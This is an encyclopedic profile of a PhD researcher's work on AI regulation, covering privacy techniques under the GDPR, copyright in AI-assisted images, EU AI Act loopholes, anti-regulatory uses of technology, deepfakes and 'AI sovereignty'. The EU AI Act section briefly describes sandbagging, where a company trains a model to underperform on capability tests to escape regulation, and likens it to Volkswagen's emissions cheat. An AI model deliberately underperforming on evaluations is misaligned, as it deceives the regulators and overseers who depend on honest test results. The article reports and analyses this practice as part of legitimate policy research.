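Yew and colleagues' main example is a deal, made public in 2018, in which Mastercard sold Google data for measuring whether online advertisements led to purchases in shops. Google said that encryption kept both sides from seeing identifying information about each other's users. Without such a method, security and commercial concerns might have prevented the exchange, so the privacy technique made a new kind of tracking possible. How intrusive this is depends on what the companies compute from the matched records. A total for an advertising campaign reveals little about any one shopper, but companies could train a model on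 the records and use it to target individuals.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. The owner encrypts the data and sends it to a server, which works on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer for the owner to decrypt. In one simple scheme, multiplying the encrypted forms of 2 and 3 produces their encrypted sum, 5. Federated learning keeps the data on people's devices. Each phone trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends back only the changes. A central server averages the changes from many phones and uses them to improve the shared model.

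Both methods reduce the damage from a data breach, but they can also make it unclear who is responsible for the processing. The GDPR assigns duties to controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and to processors, who act for them. A cloud provider that handles only encrypted data can say that it never saw personal data, and a company that uses federated learning can say that the data never left the phone. Yew and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michael Veale's point that the law might treat the phone's owner as processing the data. They also describe complaints that Microsoft called itself a processor and left schools with a controller's duties, though Microsoft set the terms. The complaints show why a company would want a processor's lighter duties, but they don't show that using encryption or federated learning would make it a processor.

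Their argument about finished models is harder to answer. Protecting the people in the training data does not protect the people on whom a company later uses the model. For example, researchers found that a language model could guess that someone lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre common there. Differential privacy would not prevent this, because the guess relies on a general pattern and not on any record of the writer.

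The best argument for privacy-preserving techniques is that they allow useful research while exposing much less data. Yew and colleagues cite an example from Boston, where employers contributed wage data to a joint calculation of pay gaps by race and gender without revealing their payrolls to one another. Hospitals could use similar methods to study patients whose records they cannot share. The legal exemptions also give companies a reason to pay to protect data. If a company had the same duties with or without encryption, it might collect the raw data, get consent through its terms of service and put people at risk of a worse breach.

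Yew and colleagues reply that contributors to the Boston project were told beforehand what it would calculate and supplied their data for that purpose. That difference matters, but it lies in how people use the techniques, so it supports setting conditions on the exemptions more than abolishing them. The paper also does not establish how often companies adopt these techniques to escape the law. It quotes researchers who found that most uses of secure joint computation, the family that includes private set intersection, involved data that privacy law did not protect. This could mean that the law has a large gap or that those companies had no need of an exemption.

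Their main proposal is to make exemptions for anonymized data conditional on a duty to everyone the system affects, whether or not their data was used to build it. They also want technical limits on how long, how often and for what calculations a company can use data, even if it is encrypted. A company that withholds information from regulators on privacy grounds would have to show that the risk to privacy justified doing so. These measures address the harm more directly than a rule about identifiability would, but they would be expensive to enforce because a regulator would have to track what a company does with a model after training it.

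*You Still See Me* was runner-up for best student paper at AIES in 2024, one of four papers to receive an award from 458 submissions, according to Stuart-Cunningham. Longiaru, Negrón and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about the workplace in *The “Privacy” Trap*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society and two labour groups. They warn that employers can use privacy-preserving AI to analyse and control workers without "touching" their personal data, and call for new workplace rights and stronger enforcement of existing laws. Yew later extended the idea beyond privacy in her work with Brian Judge on "anti-regulatory AI".

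### Claiming authorship of AI-assisted art

Yew's third project from this period looked at how software design could help people meet a legal standard. *Copyrighting Generative AI Co-Creations* (Huang, Yew and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how an artist who uses an image generator could show enough control over the result to claim copyright. Jeff Huang, a computer scientist at Brown, led the paper, which appeared at DIS, a conference on the design of interactive systems.

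The US Copyright Office requires a human author. It refused to register a picture that Jason Allen made with the image generator Midjourney. Allen had tried more than 600 prompts, and the Office took the need for so many attempts as evidence that users did not control the tool. It let Kristina Kashtanova keep her copyright in the text and arrangement of a graphic novel but not in the Midjourney images, partly because she could not predict what the program would make.

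Huang and colleagues noticed that the office used "predictable" in two senses: that a program gives the same output for the same prompt, or that the artist knows what to expect. A program that produces the same cat every time can still give it a pose the artist didn't expect. They proposed that creative software record evidence of both kinds of predictability: the prompts, sketches and edits behind each version, the settings that control randomness, and whether the output was likely or unlikely. When a step involved a lot of chance, the software could ask the artist to choose instead. Regulators could then offer legal protection, known as a safe harbour, to artists who worked this way.

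They use a test from a 1930 case about a play and a film to decide when a prompt amounts to authorship. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas behind it, and the judge, Learned Hand, described a scale running from a work's details to its most general theme. "Draw a cat" is close to a bare idea, while a prompt that fixes the cat's pose, the position of each cloud and the colour of the sky is closer to expression and leaves less for the program to fill in.

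Huang and colleagues support the proposal with past legal decisions. They did not build the software or try it with artists, and they acknowledge that testing the idea would require such tools and new applications for registration. The decisions they discuss also show that predictability is an imperfect measure of authorship. In 1951 a federal appeals court said that an engraver could claim a variation caused by a clap of thunder, while in 1991 the Supreme Court denied protection to a telephone directory whose alphabetical order was entirely predictable. Reducing the randomness might therefore make an image more predictable without strengthening the artist's claim to authorship.

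A detailed record could still help, but probably not if it contains only prompts. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office required evidence of human creative contributions and said that even an elaborate prompt did not count, according to Tech Brew's *What businesses should know about copyright and AI content* (2025). Sketches and hand edits would be better evidence. A log of 600 attempts could hurt an American artist's case, as it did Allen's, but it might be more useful in China, where the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user's copyright in an AI-generated image in 2023 because the image reflected the user's intellectual investment.

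## Company responses to AI law, and her present role, 2025–2026

Yew had studied how companies adapt to copyright and data protection laws that predate modern AI. In 2025 she turned to the EU AI Act and asked how companies might arrange their products to avoid its stricter rules.

### Loopholes in the EU AI Act

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) searched the AI Act for weaknesses, much as security researchers "red team" a computer system by attacking it to find its flaws before someone else does. They were looking for "avoision", the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To count as avoision, a strategy must comply with the letter of the act, defeat its purpose and save the company money.

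Companies have a financial incentive to find technically lawful ways to avoid the act. Openly breaking it risks fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. They sort the possible avoidance strategies by how much of the act a company would escape.

A company avoids the EU's AI Act entirely if its product is outside the act's scope. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers instead used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations, which gave them similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified. The AI Act defines an AI system as machine-based and designed to operate with some autonomy, so an AI company might try something similar by having its model only advise a human decision-maker, then arguing that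 the model has no autonomy. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the risk of harm might hardly change. The argument would be weak in court, however, because the same definition lists "recommendations" among an AI system's outputs.

Other strategies rely on exemptions. The act does not cover systems developed solely for scientific research, and it relaxes some duties for general-purpose models released under open-source licences. A company could describe commercial work as research, much as Japan used a research exemption from whaling limits to kill about 330 whales a year. It could also release an "open-source" model that hardly anyone else can afford to run, which would do little for the other developers the EU meant the exemption to help. The open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems or the general-purpose models that the act classes as posing systemic risk.

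A company that cannot avoid the act can try to qualify for a category with fewer duties. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating point operations, a measure of computation. Suppose a company trains a large model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, then uses that model's answers to train a small one with $10^{24}$. If the company sells only the small model, it can argue that its product is well below the threshold, even if the small model performs nearly as well as the large one.

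Regulators can also classify a model by its capabilities, which gives companies a reason to choose tests on which their models do badly or to train a model to underperform, known as sandbagging. Yew and colleagues compare sandbagging to the software Volkswagen used to reduce its cars' emissions during tests. That software was illegal, so the comparison suggests that sandbagging would be evasion rather than avoision.

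Duties also depend on a company's role. The provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, has more duties than the deployer, which uses it. A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, so it might steer the model with written prompts instead of training it further, even if the result were the same.

These are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence of companies responding to the act in these ways, and that no court had interpreted it. Their historical examples show that companies look for loopholes, but not that these ones would work. EU courts usually read a law in light of its purpose, which should make purely literal defences less reliable than they seem.

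Yew and colleagues suggest that lawmakers state explicitly that adding a person or ordinary software to an AI system does not take it out of scope. European standards bodies could specify what an open-source release must include and how to count computation when training is spread over many devices. Independent assessors, rather than companies, could also judge risk. This would probably help most, because many of the strategies depend on a company classifying itself, but according to the act, assessors still lack experience with AI.

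The EU revised the act in June 2026, mainly to delay parts of it. Yew and colleagues had expected it to be in full effect by 2027. The deadline for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in education, is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the remaining high-risk rules follow in August 2028, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began the same day (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year of full effect.

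The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, companies will have had more time to prepare for the high-risk rules, and many of the ambiguities Yew and colleagues found will remain when the rules begin.

Yew had already worked with Bill Marino, a computer scientist at Cambridge, on helping companies that do want to comply. Developers often build products from other people's datasets and models, and cannot tell whether the whole product is lawful without information from each supplier. In *Compliance Cards*, Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) proposed that every supplier fill in a standard, machine-readable card about its component. A program then applies the act's requirements, written as if-then rules, to all the cards and predicts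 whether the product complies. A developer could use the program to check a new dataset before adding it.

The prediction is only as accurate as the suppliers' answers. A company could also run the program repeatedly to find the cheapest design that passes, much like the behaviour Yew and Marino warned about a year later. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that only automated methods can keep up with AI regulation, and propose a way to measure how well such methods work.

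### Protective technology and regulation

Companies can also try to influence which rules lawmakers write. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that technologies that companies present as protective can help them do this. Yew and Judge presented the paper in November 2025 at EAAMO, a conference on algorithms and access to opportunity.

Their framework comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote about file sharing in 2003. Wu distinguished mechanisms of avoidance, which lower the cost of an existing law, from mechanisms of change, which alter the law in a company's favour. A company avoids a law by making violations harder to detect or by getting the same result in a way the law does not cover. For change, Wu mainly had lobbying in mind. Yew and Judge argue that technology can serve that purpose too, and they sort six technologies under the two headings:

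| Technology | Mechanism | How companies present it | How it can reduce regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Avoidance | Privacy and security | Companies can argue that encrypted data is not personal data |
| Decentralized training | Avoidance | Privacy and shared benefits | Companies can say they never collected the data |
| Synthetic data | Avoidance | Privacy and less bias | Generated data may need no consent and have no copyright owner |
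| Open-source models | Change | Innovation | Companies can ask for exemptions |
| Evaluations | Change | Scientific rigour | Voluntary commitments can take the place of binding rules |
| Alignment techniques | Change | Safety without constant human input | Automation can obscure who did the work and who is liable |

The half on avoidance extends Yew's earlier argument about privacy-preserving techniques to synthetic data, which AI models often generate. For example, Adobe promoted its Firefly image generator as designed not to infringe copyright, but as much as 14% of its training data may have come from another generator, Midjourney, which had been trained on real images.

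In its 2021 comments on the draft AI Act, Google argued that methods such as federated learning would keep it from seeing the data, and so from showing that it met the draft's dataset requirements. This is a real technical difficulty, but it may have a technical solution. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that differential privacy could let a company report how much of each kind of content a dataset contains without exposing individual records.

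The most contentious part of *Anti-Regulatory AI* is about evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks built on if-then commitments, under which the company will add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Yew and Judge argue that companies make two claims about these tests that reinforce each other. Companies call the tests rigorous, which makes voluntary commitments look sufficient, and they call the science "nascent", which makes binding law look premature and more research look urgent. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a proposed California law that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies also pay for some of the research, which adds to the tests' authority.

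There is a good case for Amodei's position. If a legislature wrote a particular test into law, companies might have to keep using it after researchers had found it misleading. He also saw benefits in pushing companies to invest in the science. The two claims are compatible because a test can be good enough to justify a precaution but too unreliable to decide whether a company broke the law. Evaluations also don't have to replace regulation, since the AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which models are subject to extra duties.

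This leaves open who should check the companies' results. Yew and Judge cite a 2025 report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, often did not publish its findings or say whether companies had acted on them.

Yew and Judge's discussion of alignment, the subject of Yew's research group at MIT, focuses on methods in which one AI model judges another, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model checks outputs against written principles. They argue that talk of automatic safety draws attention away from the people who label data and makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. They point to a European Parliament document stating that Constitutional AI "ensures" that a system follows its rules, which the technique cannot guarantee. Their point about liability is less convincing, because automating a safety test does not change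 which company released the model.

Yew and Judge show that companies cited these technologies when asking for lighter rules, and that the EU exempted some open-source AI after Google asked it to. They do not show how much the technologies added to the effect of ordinary lobbying. Their argument is easier to accept but harder to test because they do not claim that the technologies necessarily fail to protect people, or that companies necessarily misdescribe them.

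Developers also cannot recall an openly released model once people have downloaded it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), by Kamachee, Casper and colleagues including Yew, examines how such models contribute to sexual deepfakes made without consent. The team searched six Reddit forums, the model-sharing site Civitai and an archive of it for ten popular families of downloadable video models, using sexual content in general as a proxy for abuse. Alibaba's Wan 2.x family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos they counted on Civitai, but also for 91% of the other videos, so the first figure mostly reflects its popularity. Their evidence on image models is stronger. Searches for sexual content returned more than 179,000 results for the first generation of Stable Diffusion and only 128 for the second, whose developer had filtered such material out of the training data. The second generation was also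 less popular for other reasons, but a smaller share of its variants were sexual. The team advises developers to filter training data, suppress any remaining ability after training, test whether users can restore it with further training, and release models in stages. The EU's 2026 amendments also widened restrictions on these deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

### Selling AI sovereignty

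Governments buy from AI companies as well as regulating them, and many want AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI systems, data and computing they depend on. In *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race*, a July 2025 essay for Tech Policy Press, Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian argue that companies now sell governments "sovereignty as a service". Nvidia supplies chips for national data centres, Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer sovereign cloud services, and other companies promote models for national languages. These deals may make the buyer more dependent, since the seller can also provide the software and training, and may be able to switch a service off remotely. Yew and her co-authors compare the deals to the railways and ports that European companies built in colonies in the 19th century.

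Yew and Kate Creasey, a historian at Brown, led the longer paper on the subject, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, which appeared in January 2026. They use four established meanings of sovereignty: control over what crosses a border, effective authority at home, freedom from outside authority, and recognition by other states. A product can provide one without the others. For example, an American company's European cloud may keep data inside the EU, but the US CLOUD Act could still require the company to hand it over.

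The paper's main comparison is with oil in the Middle East. Aramco, then American-owned, described its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernize the country, and Nvidia now describes its national projects in similar terms. In Iran, the British company that later became BP used complicated royalty formulas, which turned disputes over who controlled the oil into arguments about calculation. Foreign oil companies also trained local people, but mostly to operate equipment, so producing countries still needed foreign expertise after nationalizing their oil.

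Yew and colleagues want governments to measure how much technical knowledge a sovereign AI deal passes on. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, but that makes India more independent only if the developers can also use their skills with other companies' products. Since its nationalization, Aramco has scored its suppliers on local training, research and pay, and governments could score AI suppliers in a similar way.

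The second recommendation is to trace what data and energy go into these services and who benefits from them. Yew and colleagues extend this concern to the people who prepare data for multilingual models. One contractor, Scale AI, paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with oil has limits. Oil companies came to buy a resource that existed only in certain places, whereas AI companies offer to build one almost anywhere, which could leave governments in a weaker position. A state that took over its oil fields still had the oil, but the chips in a data centre would soon become outdated, and the state would probably need the same suppliers to replace them.

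Governments nonetheless have reasons to invest in national AI. GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, contrary to the South Korean government's position, which prompted Korean efforts to build domestic models. Singapore's SEA-LION handled Indonesian languages better than leading commercial models did. Such projects can be useful even if they depend on foreign components. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found that large companies' sovereignty products often rearrange dependence without ending it, and that most smaller suppliers also build on foreign technology. But they see a benefit in spreading dependence over several suppliers, and advise governments to widen their choices while keeping access to the best models.

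García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) point out in *Programmable Sovereignty* that if sovereignty means being able to build everything at home, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can have it. They propose that other countries specialize and coordinate. Yew and colleagues do not tell governments to stay out of sovereign AI projects, and their questions about training and data could help a government choose between suppliers. Their criticism is strongest where a company calls a product sovereign but keeps control of it. In *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, Jang similarly found from news coverage that the term often hides dependence on American companies such as Nvidia.

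### Present role

As of November 2026, Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign still listed Yew as a PhD student in computer science. *Anti-Regulatory AI* also lists her as affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, where her co-author Brian Judge works. That affiliation dates from November 2025 and may have ended, because the sovereignty paper of January 2026 lists her only at Brown. That same month, Yew announced a fellowship at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science at Berkeley.
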